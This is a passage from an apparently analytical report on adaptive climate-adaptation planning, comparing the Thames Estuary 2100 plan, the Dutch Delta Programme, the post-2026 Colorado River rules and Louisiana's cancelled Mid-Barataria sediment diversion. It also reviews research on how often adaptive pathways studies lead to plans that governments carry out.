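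The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. The plan covers tidal flooding to the end of the century "and beyond", so 2100 is not an endpoint. The planners worked out what the estuary would need at different water levels, up to a worst case in which the highest tides rose 2.7 metres by 2100. They expected adaptation to reach its limits if the sea rose by more than 5 metres.

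Bloemen and colleagues distinguish between responses, portfolios and options. A "response" is a single measure, such as a barrier, a raised section of wall or an emergency plan. A "portfolio" is a set of responses that together deal with a particular rise in water level, and an "option" is a sequence of portfolios for the next hundred years. One option postpones building a barrage (a dam across the estuary) until the water is high enough to justify it.

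The planners set dates for the work by assuming that sea level would rise 90 cm by 2100, which would require an improved or new barrier to be working by about 2070. If the sea rises faster, the agency brings the dates forward. The 2021 review proposed changing the year by which the defences must reach the height planned for each stage, but not the height itself.

The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier operates, the number of people and properties at risk, erosion, habitat, the estuary's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flooding. It is due to check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

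The Environment Agency has kept to this timetable with modest delays. It carried out the first five-year review in 2016 and published the updated plan, due in 2022, in April 2023. It had expected to do the 15-year monitoring in 2025. *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its web page for the plan's documents, records that a summary appeared on 6 August 2026.

### Why the barrier should close no more than 50 times a year

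One of the plan's thresholds is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The agency wants to stay within that limit because engineers cannot do essential maintenance while the gates are in use, and a barrier that gets less maintenance is more likely to fail when London needs it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* adds that frequent closures harm water quality upstream and obstruct ships.

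The number of closures depends on the height of the walls upstream. Suppose, using invented figures, that the walls can hold back a 5-metre tide and ten tides a year are higher than that, so the barrier has to close ten times a year. If the sea rises by 30 cm, the barrier also has to close for every tide that would once have reached between 4.7 and 5 metres. If there are 50 of those a year, it closes 60 times. Raising the walls by 30 cm would bring the number back to ten.

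So far the barrier has been well within the limit. A Guardian article, reposted by e-mc2.gr as *Before the flood*, counts four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. But PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that 50 closures came in the winter of 2013/14 alone, which leaves only 24 for the rest of that decade. The trend is hard to judge from such an uneven series, and the agency cannot wait for the average to reach 50, because raising the walls takes many years.

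It therefore relies on projections. Brand and Haigh describe a computer tool that simulates many possible futures for the barrier, with different sea levels, storm surges, river flows and improvements in forecasting, and gives the minimum, average and maximum number of closures. The plan's deadlines were adjusted because of its results.

### What the 2023 update changed

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new dates.

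| Task | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to improve or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the improved or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

Monitoring changed the upstream deadline more than any other. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the average sea level rose about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency also used the highest rate of rise in the 2018 national climate projections for its review. A faster rise brings forward the date when the barrier reaches 50 closures a year, so the walls that keep closures down have to be raised sooner.

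The deadline for choosing the barrier moved because the agency allowed more time for planning and approval, not because of tide-gauge readings. The barrier must still work by 2070, but the agency in effect raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. It made a similar change downstream, where the deadline stayed at 2040 but the time set aside for planning rose from five years to between 10 and 15. Planning there must therefore start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

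The update also reopened the choice of barrier. In 2012 the planners favoured either improving the present barrier or building a new one downstream at Long Reach. A new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer together. The agency kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier further east at Gravesend Reach, and will reassess them by 2030. After ten years of monitoring, the government was therefore less sure what to build and had ten years less to decide. Monitoring will not necessarily narrow a choice, though the planners had not wasted that time if their earlier preference rested on figures that no longer held.

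### Whether the barrier will last until 2070

The barrier's designers expected it to serve until 2030. Under the 2023 plan, it is expected to protect London until 2070, according to a summary of an August 2026 Financial Times report by the IET, a British engineering institution. The report says officials have now told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it closes more often than they had anticipated. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build, according to another summary of the report by the Greenwich Wire, a local news site.

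If construction takes 30 years, the longest estimate, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, ten years before the current deadline. A barrier needed by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020, before the agency had published its first ten-year review. If construction takes 20 years, the decision dates are 2040 and 2030 respectively. The 2040 deadline is therefore early enough only if the barrier is not needed before 2060 and can be built in 20 years or less.

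The report also gives 2035 as the year when closures are likely to reach 50. The plan allows until 2050 to raise the upstream walls, so the agency would need another way to limit closures for up to 15 years. In *Before the flood*, Ivan Haigh, who worked on the projection tool, suggests no longer closing the barrier for river floods. Operators do this to keep the tide out so that the swollen river has room to drain. Haigh expects the barrier to reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if these closures continue. If the agency stops them, improves its forecasts and eventually raises London's defences, he is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060. The agency would then have to protect people beside the upper river from those floods in another way.

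The agency has not publicly adopted the earlier dates. Its flood director, Caroline Douglass, told the Financial Times that it was "actively assessing options" for upgrading or replacing the barrier. Barrier operations are one of the ten indicators, so the warning shows that the monitoring is working as intended. Whether it leads to an earlier decision depends on ministers, who would have to find £20 billion for a structure that might open six elections later.

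### What the government has built on the Thames

The government approved a £350 million budget for the first ten years of work. The resulting programme, TEAM2100, began in 2015, and ICE's *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)* puts its cost at £450 million. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* reports that contractors refurbished or replaced defences and better protected more than 34,000 homes. In 2021, 97.5 per cent of the estuary's tidal defences met or exceeded their target condition.

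These repairs are useful, but almost any plan would have included them, because the defences were old and London needed them to be sound whether the sea rose by 30 cm or 2 metres. The adaptive plan contributed by letting the agency do the repairs first and postpone the expensive choice. It also led the government to earmark land for future defences, which Bloemen and colleagues count as an achievement because developers wanted the same land. The agency has asked for visions by 2030 of how each stretch of riverside will accommodate higher walls.

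Monitoring has therefore changed deadlines and some planning on land, but not yet what anyone has built. The plan schedules the upgrades for 2035 to 2050, and funding is not guaranteed even then. Bloemen and colleagues report that the agency aimed for benefits approaching eight times the cost across its flood programme. A project with benefits of only twice its cost could be well worth building and still lose funding to projects with higher returns.

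### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme covers the whole of the Netherlands, much of which is below sea level. The national government, provinces, municipalities and regional water authorities run it together, and a Delta Commissioner coordinates the work. In September 2014 they sent parliament five "Delta Decisions". One set new standards for flood protection, one dealt with fresh water, and one aimed to make towns and countryside more resilient to the climate. The other two set the main choices for the IJsselmeer, the lake in the earlier route map, and for the Rhine-Meuse delta.

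The proposal contained 14 pathways to 2100. The one for the Rotterdam area divides the century into three periods, ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100, and shows measures that the government will carry out side by side. It also includes preparations, such as reserving land to widen rivers and studying whether to send more of the Rhine's water down one branch than another. The result of that study affects how high engineers must build the dikes along each branch. Parliament accepted the proposal and allocated €17 billion up to 2028.

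The programme has a Signal Group of research institutes that reports on new knowledge, the climate, the economy and what society wants, and warns of approaching thresholds. The partners review all the regional strategies every six years, and every 12 years they consider whether the flood standards need revising.

Much of the spending had little to do with uncertainty about the future. Bloemen and colleagues roughly estimate that climate change and sinking land account for 40 per cent of the reasons for investing in flood protection. The rest comes from overdue maintenance and standards that reflected the population and wealth of the early 1960s.

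The Dutch plan for the years to 2050 also relies less on waiting for signals than the word "adaptive" suggests. The flood standards that took effect in 2017 are based on conditions near the severe end of the programme's four scenarios: two degrees of warming, 35 cm of sea-level rise, 14 per cent more winter rain and a population of 20 million. The government is building for those conditions now and using the pathways mainly for the period after 2050.

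The choice of goal was political. Bloemen and colleagues cite research by the Dutch Central Planning Bureau on a century of large flood projects, which found that politicians usually chose the goal on political grounds and then used cost-effectiveness studies to decide how to reach it. This partly answers the suspicion that ministers decide first and commission the analysis afterwards, because what they decided first was the standard of safety, and the analysis then helped to choose the means. A planning method needs somebody to set that standard, and nobody set one for fresh water.

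### Fresh water without a precise standard

The 2014 plan included pathways for fresh water as well as floods. Planners then tried to work out when the country would need the next generation of measures. To do this, they had to find the adaptation thresholds, which Bloemen and colleagues call tipping points, and estimate when each would be reached under different climate and economic scenarios. By 2017 they had put the attempt on hold because the policy objectives were too imprecise to give even an approximate date.

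Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the country now runs short of water once in 40 years, and that shortages become twice as frequent every 25 years. If the objective is to have a shortage no more than once in 20 years, the present measures will be enough for 25 years. They will last 50 years if the objective is once in ten years, and 75 if it is once in five. A government that has promised only "enough" fresh water cannot say which date applies, even with the perfect forecast assumed here.

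The IJsselmeer study avoided the problem because its researchers chose their own test, one shortage in ten years. In practice such a number is contentious, because it sets how often farmers, shipping companies and conservationists must expect a shortage, and each group may want a different number.

Postponing the decision on whether to supply more water affects what farmers and companies do in the meantime. Bloemen and colleagues point out that farmers who expect the government to supply more water may expand crops that depend on it, which would make the next drought worse. Postponement discourages this, but it also gives companies less reason to invest in purifying water or growing salt-tolerant crops than a firm decision not to supply more would.

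The government could still act on a vague objective, because people who disagree about the right number can agree to store more water and waste less. It began with measures of this kind, but progress was poor. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that almost three quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase, 2015 to 2021, ran late. Spending reached €513 million, 40 per cent over the budget of €365 million. A new decree on the level of the IJsselmeer took five years longer than planned, and a monitoring project to measure the flow in one branch of the Rhine continuously was four years late.

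The court was especially concerned because these were supposed to be the easy measures, and many had already been planned before the programme adopted them. It urged the minister to make the objectives for water shortages more concrete and to plan more realistically. It also found that measures often stayed on schedule where the minister shared the cost and involved regional authorities early. Imprecise objectives therefore only partly explain the delays, though they are the main reason the pathways have no dates.

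The summary of the programme for 2027, Deltaprogramma (2026), states the aim as a country that is resilient to water shortage by 2050. It still lists setting goals for water availability as a task, nine years after the planners suspended their work on the thresholds. The aim is imprecise even with a date, because a government could declare the country resilient in 2050 whether it ran short of water once a decade or once a century.

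### Sand, which needs no threshold

The Dutch defend much of their coast by depositing sand just offshore, where it reduces erosion by waves. They can adjust the amount each year, depending on how fast the sea is rising. Bloemen and colleagues note that planners cannot identify a threshold for this measure and do not need one.

If a strip of coast covers 500 square kilometres and the sea rises 2 mm in a year, raising the whole strip by the same amount takes a million cubic metres of sand. If the sea rises 4 mm, it takes two million. A planner who gets one year's figure wrong can correct it the next year, and nobody has to predict the sea level in 2080. A government cannot build a storm surge barrier this way, adding a twentieth of it each year and stopping if the sea stops rising.

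Sand nourishment thus comes close to Lindblom's ideal, in which officials make a small change, watch the result and adjust. It works with a direction and a standard to maintain, and it avoids most of the problems with triggers and lead times. But it depends on a continuing supply of sand. The programme for 2027 calls for keeping sand available for the future, which may mean refusing other uses of the seabed. If the sea rose faster than ships could deliver sand, the government would need to set a threshold.

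### How long a river takes to reveal a trend

Dates also depend on how soon planners can detect a change, and changes in peak river flows take especially long to detect. Bloemen and colleagues cite Dutch research that combined measurements with models. It found that even if climate change is rapid, though not extreme, statisticians could need three to four decades to reliably separate its effect on peak flows from natural variation.

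A textbook formula shows why. Let b be the yearly trend and s the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year departs from the trend. If each year's departure is independent of the last, the number of years needed before the measured trend is twice its likely error is roughly

n = (7 × s ÷ b)^(2/3).

For an imaginary river whose yearly peak flow averages 8,000 cubic metres a second, with a standard deviation of 2,000, n is about 38 years if climate change adds 60 cubic metres a second each year, and about 60 years if it adds 30. For a coast where yearly sea level has a standard deviation of 30 mm and rises 3.6 mm a year, n is about 15 years.

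A city that waited 38 years for proof and then took 20 years to widen its river would finish in year 58. By then the average peak flow would have risen by almost 3,500 cubic metres a second, or more than 40 per cent. This kind of monitoring is accurate but far too slow to use as a trigger.

The Thames planners have the same difficulty. In their 2021 review, they found that river flows had been increasing but could not tell whether the change was lasting or due to chance, so the agency decided to keep collecting data. The evidence on sea level over the same period was much clearer.

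Planners can look for an indirect signpost, such as the low summer flows that helped in the simulations of the Rhine. Another option, which Bloemen and colleagues suggest for heat waves, is to run large sets of climate simulations every ten years to estimate how much likelier a once-in-a-century event has become. These simulations give earlier warning, but people who distrust the model can dispute its results in a way that they could not dispute forty years of measurements.

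### The Dutch review of 2026

The Delta Programme completed its second six-yearly review in September 2026. The Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, handed the results to the infrastructure minister after a summer of drought. The Rhine was at its lowest in 80 years, and the government had officially declared a water shortage. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the review found carrying on as before was "not an option". Verdaas wanted to raise spending on floods, fresh water and adaptation from about 1 per cent of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 per cent.

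The review calls for new pumps at IJmuiden so that rivers can still drain when the sea is higher. The broadcaster NOS priced them at about €2 billion. The review also recommends storing more water in the IJsselmeer and preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges. It accepts that engineering will not be enough. *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (Deltaprogramma, 2026), which announced the results, warns that the Dutch will have to use their land differently and that this will affect people's livelihoods. Some farmers may have to change their crops as salt water moves inland.

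Bloemen and colleagues had worried about this kind of change. Pathways tend to begin with small improvements, such as higher dikes, and leave drastic changes, such as damming an open estuary, for later. But each improvement adds to what a government has spent on the present system and makes the government more reluctant to switch. Planners in both countries knew they would eventually have to switch, but neither plan explained how.

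The 2026 review begins to address this. Deltaprogramma (2025), a page later updated with the results, describes a "development agenda" for preparing large decisions that the country cannot or need not take yet, including how to respond to extreme sea level rise. A second agenda is meant to turn agreements into policy at every level of government.

It is too early to know whether the money will follow. In a debate earlier that year in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), one member said the Delta Fund already had too little for the planned work. The water board HHNK stressed investment in fresh water in its response, *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*. In late October, the heads of twelve water boards again asked for more direction, cooperation and investment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dijkgraven willen meer investeringen in beschikbaarheid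 zoetwater* (2026).

### What two cases can show without a comparison

The Thames and Dutch plans show that governments can run adaptive plans for a long time. Officials kept collecting data and publishing reviews through elections and changes of minister. They also brought dates forward, even though they could have used the plans' adaptiveness as an excuse to delay. Participants in the Dutch programme credited the approach with linking short-term decisions to long-term aims.

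Neither case shows that London or Rotterdam is safer than it would have been under a conventional plan. Officials with a fixed plan would also have repaired old walls, and they might have revised their dates when new projections came out. Both countries are rich and have expert water authorities, and their people remember the North Sea flood of 1953, so they might have managed well with any method.

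The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that a flood plan is good. A city with a one-in-1,000 chance of flooding each year has a 98.6 per cent chance of avoiding a flood over the 14 years since 2012. If the yearly risk were one in 100, it would still have an 87 per cent chance. The results that would distinguish a good plan from a poor one, such as whether a barrier is finished in time, are decades away.

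The Dutch applied the same approach to floods and fresh water, under the same commissioner and fund. Flood protection had numerical standards and a deadline, while fresh water had no precise standard and therefore no usable thresholds. This gives some support to the view that the method needs a precise standard, although floods also frighten voters more than droughts do, and governments have been spending money on flood protection for longer.

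A 2016 study of English flood authorities by Kuklicke and Demeritt, cited by Bloemen and colleagues, found that a fixed allowance for climate change worked better than a more adaptive approach. National guidance for rivers was to add 20 per cent to peak flows everywhere, while the guidance for the sea changed with the latest science. Experts regarded the 20 per cent as makeshift at best, but it was quite effective in changing actual plans. The more sophisticated sea guidance made institutions more anxious about whether and how to adapt. Engineers can put a fixed 20 per cent into a design straight away, but they have a reason to wait if they expect the figure to change.

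## Robust plans in political disputes: the Colorado River and coastal Louisiana

The Thames and Dutch planners asked taxpayers to fund defences that protect almost everybody behind them. On the Colorado River and the Louisiana coast, a plan that works also takes something from particular people, such as water from farmers or oyster beds from oystermen. Analysts in both places used robust decision making on a large scale, but they could not settle who should bear the losses.

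### A river with more claims than water

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico, including 30 Native American tribes. A 1922 compact allocated 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty committed another 1.5 million acre-feet a year to Mexico, bringing the total to 16.5 million.

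The river carries far less than that. In the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck put its natural flow (what it would carry if nobody upstream took water) at 10.3 million acre-feet a year over the past seven years, 32 per cent below the twentieth-century average. Users have covered much of the gap by drawing down the reservoirs Lake Powell and Lake Mead.

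The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, had warning of this. For its 2012 Basin Study, it worked with the seven states and RAND analysts. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about reservoir operations, making 23,508 futures. One test was whether Lake Mead would stay more than 1,000 feet above sea level. Using scenario discovery, they traced most failures to a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year combined with an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Udall and Overpeck's figures imply an average of about 12 million since 2000.

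The study compared four packages of measures, from saving water to desalination, but recommended none of them. The states set up working groups, and in 2019 they agreed to deeper cuts if Lake Mead kept falling. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final environmental review of the next rules, concludes that the actions of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs from declining.

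### Testing the rules for after 2026

The main operating rules for the Colorado River date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft review, explains how the agency compared possible replacements. The agency combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, then tested each alternative in the resulting 1,200 futures up to 2060. It expects a drier river, but scientists disagree on how to assign probabilities to the possible flows.

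Each performance goal has four parts: a quantity to track, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. One goal is for Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in every month (its dam can't generate electricity below 3,490 feet). Such goals are exact, but they don't describe a final state of the river. Reclamation worked with outside experts to set goals for 17 subjects, including water deliveries, hydropower and fish. An alternative's robustness is the percentage of futures in which it meets a given goal.

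The analysts then looked for the droughts that would cause each alternative to fail. The "Supply Driven" alternative ties releases from Lake Powell to the river's recent flow. Under this alternative, the lake is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. The driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. If seven of the next ten years were like the past seven, the other three would have to average 15.6 million, more than the twentieth-century average, to keep the ten-year average above 11.9 million.

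Reclamation uses its robustness percentages to rank alternatives, not to estimate their probability of success. This only partly answers Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to counting futures, because a different mix of wet and dry futures could change the ranking. The drought limits depend much less on that mix, so officials with different forecasts can all use them.

The other alternatives also failed when the river was driest. Fleck (2026), in *In which my colleagues and I share thoughts on the future*, quotes the draft review: "In critically dry periods, all alternatives have unacceptable performance." According to the final version, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs in such futures. The analysis therefore made it clear that the states should plan to use much less water in total.

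### Who gives up the water

The states disagree about how to divide a smaller river. California's river commissioner argues that the 1922 compact obliges the Upper Basin to deliver an average of 8.25 million acre-feet a year to the Lower Basin and Mexico, however little water the river produces. *Statement from JB Hamby, Colorado River Commissioner for California* calls this obligation "fixed in law." Upper Basin officials read the clause as a promise not to deplete the river through their own use, and they blame the climate for its decline. *Feds release draft long term plans for Colorado River management* (Native News Online) reports that they also object to further cuts because they already use much less water than the downstream states. The Lower Basin wants all seven states to share mandatory cuts in dry years.

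The table applies three rules to a year in which the river yields 10.3 million acre-feet. It leaves out the tributaries that join further downstream and evaporation from the reservoirs.

| Rule | Upper Basin (million acre-feet) | Lower Basin and Mexico (million acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| The Upper Basin delivers 8.25 million | 2.05 | 8.25 |
| The Upper Basin keeps using about 4.4 million, roughly its recent use | 4.4 | 5.9 |
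| Everyone loses the same percentage of their legal share | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Total use is the same under each rule, so the combined storage of the two reservoirs would be the same too, and the rules would do equally well on a goal for storage. They would differ on goals for water deliveries, but each gain for one basin is a loss for the other, and the robustness scores do not measure whose loss matters more.

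The states reached no long-term agreement, so the federal government decided. It issued its decision on 21 August 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* web page. The Interior Department's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reported that the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

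The government had intended to adopt rules that would last about 20 years. Instead, it adopted a ten-year framework that sets thresholds and limits, with detailed guidelines for only 2027 and 2028. This is an adaptive plan, but the government chose it partly because the states had not reached an agreement. It also provides less predictability than the new rules were supposed to, since a city deciding whether to build a water recycling plant needs to know its water supply much more than two years ahead.

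*Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal* (Yu, Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports that the Lower Basin could lose up to 3 million acre-feet a year through 2036, while the Upper Basin faces no mandatory cuts for now. The three Lower Basin states would divide half the cuts under their own plan, and the priority of their water rights would affect the rest. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) puts Arizona's loss for 2027 and 2028 at 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27 per cent of its 2.8 million acre-foot entitlement.

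Nevada sued over the federal plan for the river, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reports Arizona's claim that the cuts would devastate its economy. In November the federal government asked for more time to respond, according to *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp, 2026).

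Negotiations continue alongside the lawsuit. Hager (2026), in *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*, reports that by 4 December the federal government had received a draft agreement between Arizona, California and Nevada, although California's big farm and city water agencies still disagreed about the cuts. New voluntary conservation programmes are moving ahead in the Upper Basin, but the four states and the federal government have yet to agree on how to credit and store the saved water (Bolster, 2026, *Conservation Programs in the Colorado River’s Upper Basin Inch Forward*).

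### How Louisiana chose its coastal projects

Louisiana has lost about 1,900 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s. Levees along the Mississippi prevent floods but also keep the river's mud from replenishing the marshes, which are sinking as the sea rises. Canals dug for oil and gas have made the losses worse. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the state created a single agency, the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority, and required it to write a master plan and update it regularly.

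Louisiana's 2012 coastal plan proposed spending $50 billion over 50 years. Planners considered nearly 400 projects, including levees, marshes built from dredged mud, and diversions that would let river water and sediment through the levees. Models estimated how much land each project would build or save and how much flood damage it would prevent, under different assumptions about sea-level rise, sinking land and other conditions. A planning tool developed with RAND then searched for the set of projects that would do the most to preserve land and reduce flood damage within limits on money and sediment. Planners varied the scenarios and limits to see how the selection changed, then settled on 109 projects.

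The plan aimed for more land and less flood damage but had no ideal coastline to restore. Its 50-year horizon still affected how projects compared. Dredging creates marsh quickly, but the new marsh starts to sink once the work is finished. A diversion builds land slowly but keeps delivering sediment, so it does better when planners count the land remaining after 50 years.

This was the main argument for the Mid-Barataria sediment diversion, a gated channel through the levee south of New Orleans. It would have carried up to 75,000 cubic feet of water a second (about 2,100 cubic metres) into the Barataria Basin, one of the fastest-disappearing parts of the coast. In a 2022 review, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that by 2070 the basin would have about 21 square miles more land with the diversion than without it, and the Corps granted a permit that December. The project was to cost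 $2.26 billion, with most of the money coming from the settlement of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Construction began in August 2023.

### Why the state cancelled the diversion

The review also predicted that fresh water would kill oysters and reduce the catch of brown shrimp in a basin where many families make their living from both. The fresh water would severely harm the local bottlenose dolphins, and some communities outside the main levees would flood more often. The state set aside more than $350 million to reduce these harms or compensate people for them, but many fishermen did not think money could replace their work.

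Plaquemines Parish, the local government where the channel would be built, went to court, and work largely stopped. Jeff Landry, who became governor in January 2024, opposed the project because he considered it too expensive and a threat to the state's fishing culture. In April 2025 the Corps suspended the project's permit, and in July the state cancelled the diversion. By then the expected cost had reached about $3 billion, and the state had spent more than $500 million. State officials cited the cost, the lawsuits and the damage to fisheries, and said they would pursue a smaller diversion and more dredging.

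Environmental groups replied that, after decades of research, the state was abandoning its best chance to build lasting land. They argued that the fisheries depended on marshes that would disappear without new sediment.

The higher cost was a reason to compare the options again. Each of the 21 square miles would have cost about $108 million if the total was $2.26 billion, and about $143 million if it was $3 billion. Whether the diversion was a poor choice depends on the cost of creating the same land by dredging and maintaining it until 2070. The dispute about fishing was different, because even the supporters' figures showed that oystermen would lose.

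The timing of the gains and losses added to the difficulty. The oystermen would have lost their income within a few years of the gates opening, while much of the benefit was decades away. This resembles the earlier example of a society that must spend twenty years in a worse arrangement to reach a better one. In Louisiana, a newly elected governor abandoned the plan before that transition had properly begun.

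### Do the methods need agreement first?

In *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change* (2014), Wise, Fazey and colleagues reviewed a sample of climate adaptation research and several cases, and found many assessments of the danger but little action. By June 2012, for example, 47 of the world's poorest countries had drawn up national adaptation programmes, but few had carried them out. The measures governments did take were mostly small and dealt with immediate causes.

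Wise and colleagues argue that planners had mostly used adaptive pathways where there was an obvious decision-maker with unambiguous goals. They consider the methods "powerful tools" in such cases. But planners who take existing institutions for granted may overlook the possibility that those institutions, or the interests behind them, are preventing a solution. Wise and colleagues want planners to consider changing the institutions.

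Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016) are more hopeful in *Coping with the wickedness of public policy problems*, although they did not write it as a direct reply. In a "wicked" problem, the parties have conflicting values and even disagree about what the problem is. Kwakkel and colleagues think people solve such problems by arguing, and that models can help them argue better. Robust decision making can show the parties the trade-offs, and adaptive pathways can show them which options a decision would close off.

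They admit, however, that both methods assume the parties largely agree on which outcomes matter and on the boundaries of the system. Once analysts build a model on these assumptions, changing it is difficult and often expensive. Kwakkel and colleagues suggest running several models based on rival views of the problem. This helps more when people disagree about how a system works than when they agree on that but want different things.

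The Colorado case gives some support to their hopes. Reclamation held six training webinars and launched a website where anyone could design and test operating rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The site played a major role in shaping one of the alternatives in the draft review and helped federal agencies set the goals behind another. This is evidence that people used the method to develop options, though the number of registrations does not measure how much they learned.

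There is less evidence that the modelling helped the states compromise. The three Lower Basin states did draft an agreement, but they had a strong incentive to do so even without modelling. *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (Hager, 2026) reports that the deal would reduce Arizona's cuts, and that it stalled because California's agencies could not agree on their share. Better analysis can even make bargaining harder, because each party can see more clearly what it stands to lose.

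The boundary problem also arose on the Colorado. Reclamation's final review covers the river from Lake Powell to the Mexican border. It considers the effects of storing water that the Upper Basin saves, but not the measures that would save it. The agency left those out because nobody yet knew what they would be and many might not need federal approval. But the Lower Basin's main demand was for the Upper Basin to use less water, so much of the dispute lay outside the analysis. On this point the case supports Wise and colleagues.

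Louisiana is a harder test of their objection because it met most of their conditions. One agency had a legal duty to plan, two measurable objectives and billions of dollars from the oil spill settlement. The plan guided the state's spending for more than a decade under a Republican and a Democratic governor. But its objectives were clear partly because the planners chose to rank projects mainly by their effects on land and flood damage. Many people in the fishing communities, who would bear much of the plan's burden, cared at least as much about keeping their way of life, so the agency's clear goals did not mean that these people agreed with them.

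### When guidance is missing and when governments ignore it

A method, like a vague aim, may give people no guidance on a choice even when they accept its results. In other cases, the method ranks the options or shows that something must change, but governments don't act accordingly. Both failures occurred on the Colorado, and they need different remedies.

The states had guidance on total use, and the 2012 study identified plausible conditions in which Lake Mead would fail. The states responded, but too little and too slowly. Testing more futures or using a better algorithm would probably not have changed this. A binding rule that automatically cut everyone's use as flows fell might have, but the states would first have had to agree on it.

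They had no comparable guidance on how to divide the cuts. Two negotiators could accept all 1,200 simulations and still disagree about whether the Upper Basin should keep 2.05 million acre-feet or 4.4 million. Like the simulations, Kelly's protopia provides no weights for competing claims. The compact was supposed to settle the weights, but the states read it differently, and a court may now have to decide what it means.

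In Louisiana, the answer depends on why the governor cancelled the diversion. If the cost was decisive, the state could have used the planning tool to check whether the diversion was still worth building at $3 billion. Cancelling it would have been adaptive planning if the result was unfavourable, but would have ignored the guidance if the result was favourable. If the harm to fishing communities was decisive, the ranking by land and flood damage could not settle the matter, because the state first had to decide how much land would justify that harm.

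Planners can sometimes narrow such a gap by testing compensation along with the physical plan. On the Colorado, for instance, cities could pay farmers to leave fields unplanted in dry years, and analysts could estimate how often the cities would have to pay and how much water they would get. This might make a compromise cheaper than a lawsuit, though it would not determine who has a right to the water. The states have another chance to agree before the government issues its next guidelines, which will apply from 2029.

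## Surveys and reviews of adaptive planning in practice

London, the Netherlands, the Colorado basin and Louisiana all had expert agencies and large budgets, so their experience may not be typical. Researchers have also reviewed studies of many other places and asked participants what they thought of the methods. Most of this work is about adaptive pathways.

### How many studies led to plans

Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, searched a database for papers that cited at least one of three founding works on pathways and found 1,442. They kept the relevant papers that used the words "pathway" and "adapt" prominently, added 26 found by other means, and read the resulting 238 closely. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved stakeholders such as residents or officials.

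None of these figures measures how many plans governments carried out. A researcher could estimate when a town's sea wall will become too low, discuss the options with residents at two workshops and publish a map of pathways. That study could be one of the 68 even if the town council never saw the map. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that stakeholder involvement doesn't mean a study led to an adaptive plan. The search could also miss plans that were adopted, because a council has no reason to write a journal article about its plan.

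Haasnoot and colleagues report "limited evidence of plan implementation" and say that governments have fully implemented few pathways. Full implementation is a demanding standard for plans that cover a century, and even the Thames plan could not yet meet it. A fairer measure is whether governments have taken the first steps and set up the monitoring that later steps depend on. But only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set trigger values, usually so that a computer model could generate pathways.

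The review gives three reasons why so few plans have gone ahead. Most planning rules are static, so a plan that changes course is hard to fit into them. Officials are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about what they will be allowed to build. Developers also want quick returns, and the politicians who grant permission soon face another election.

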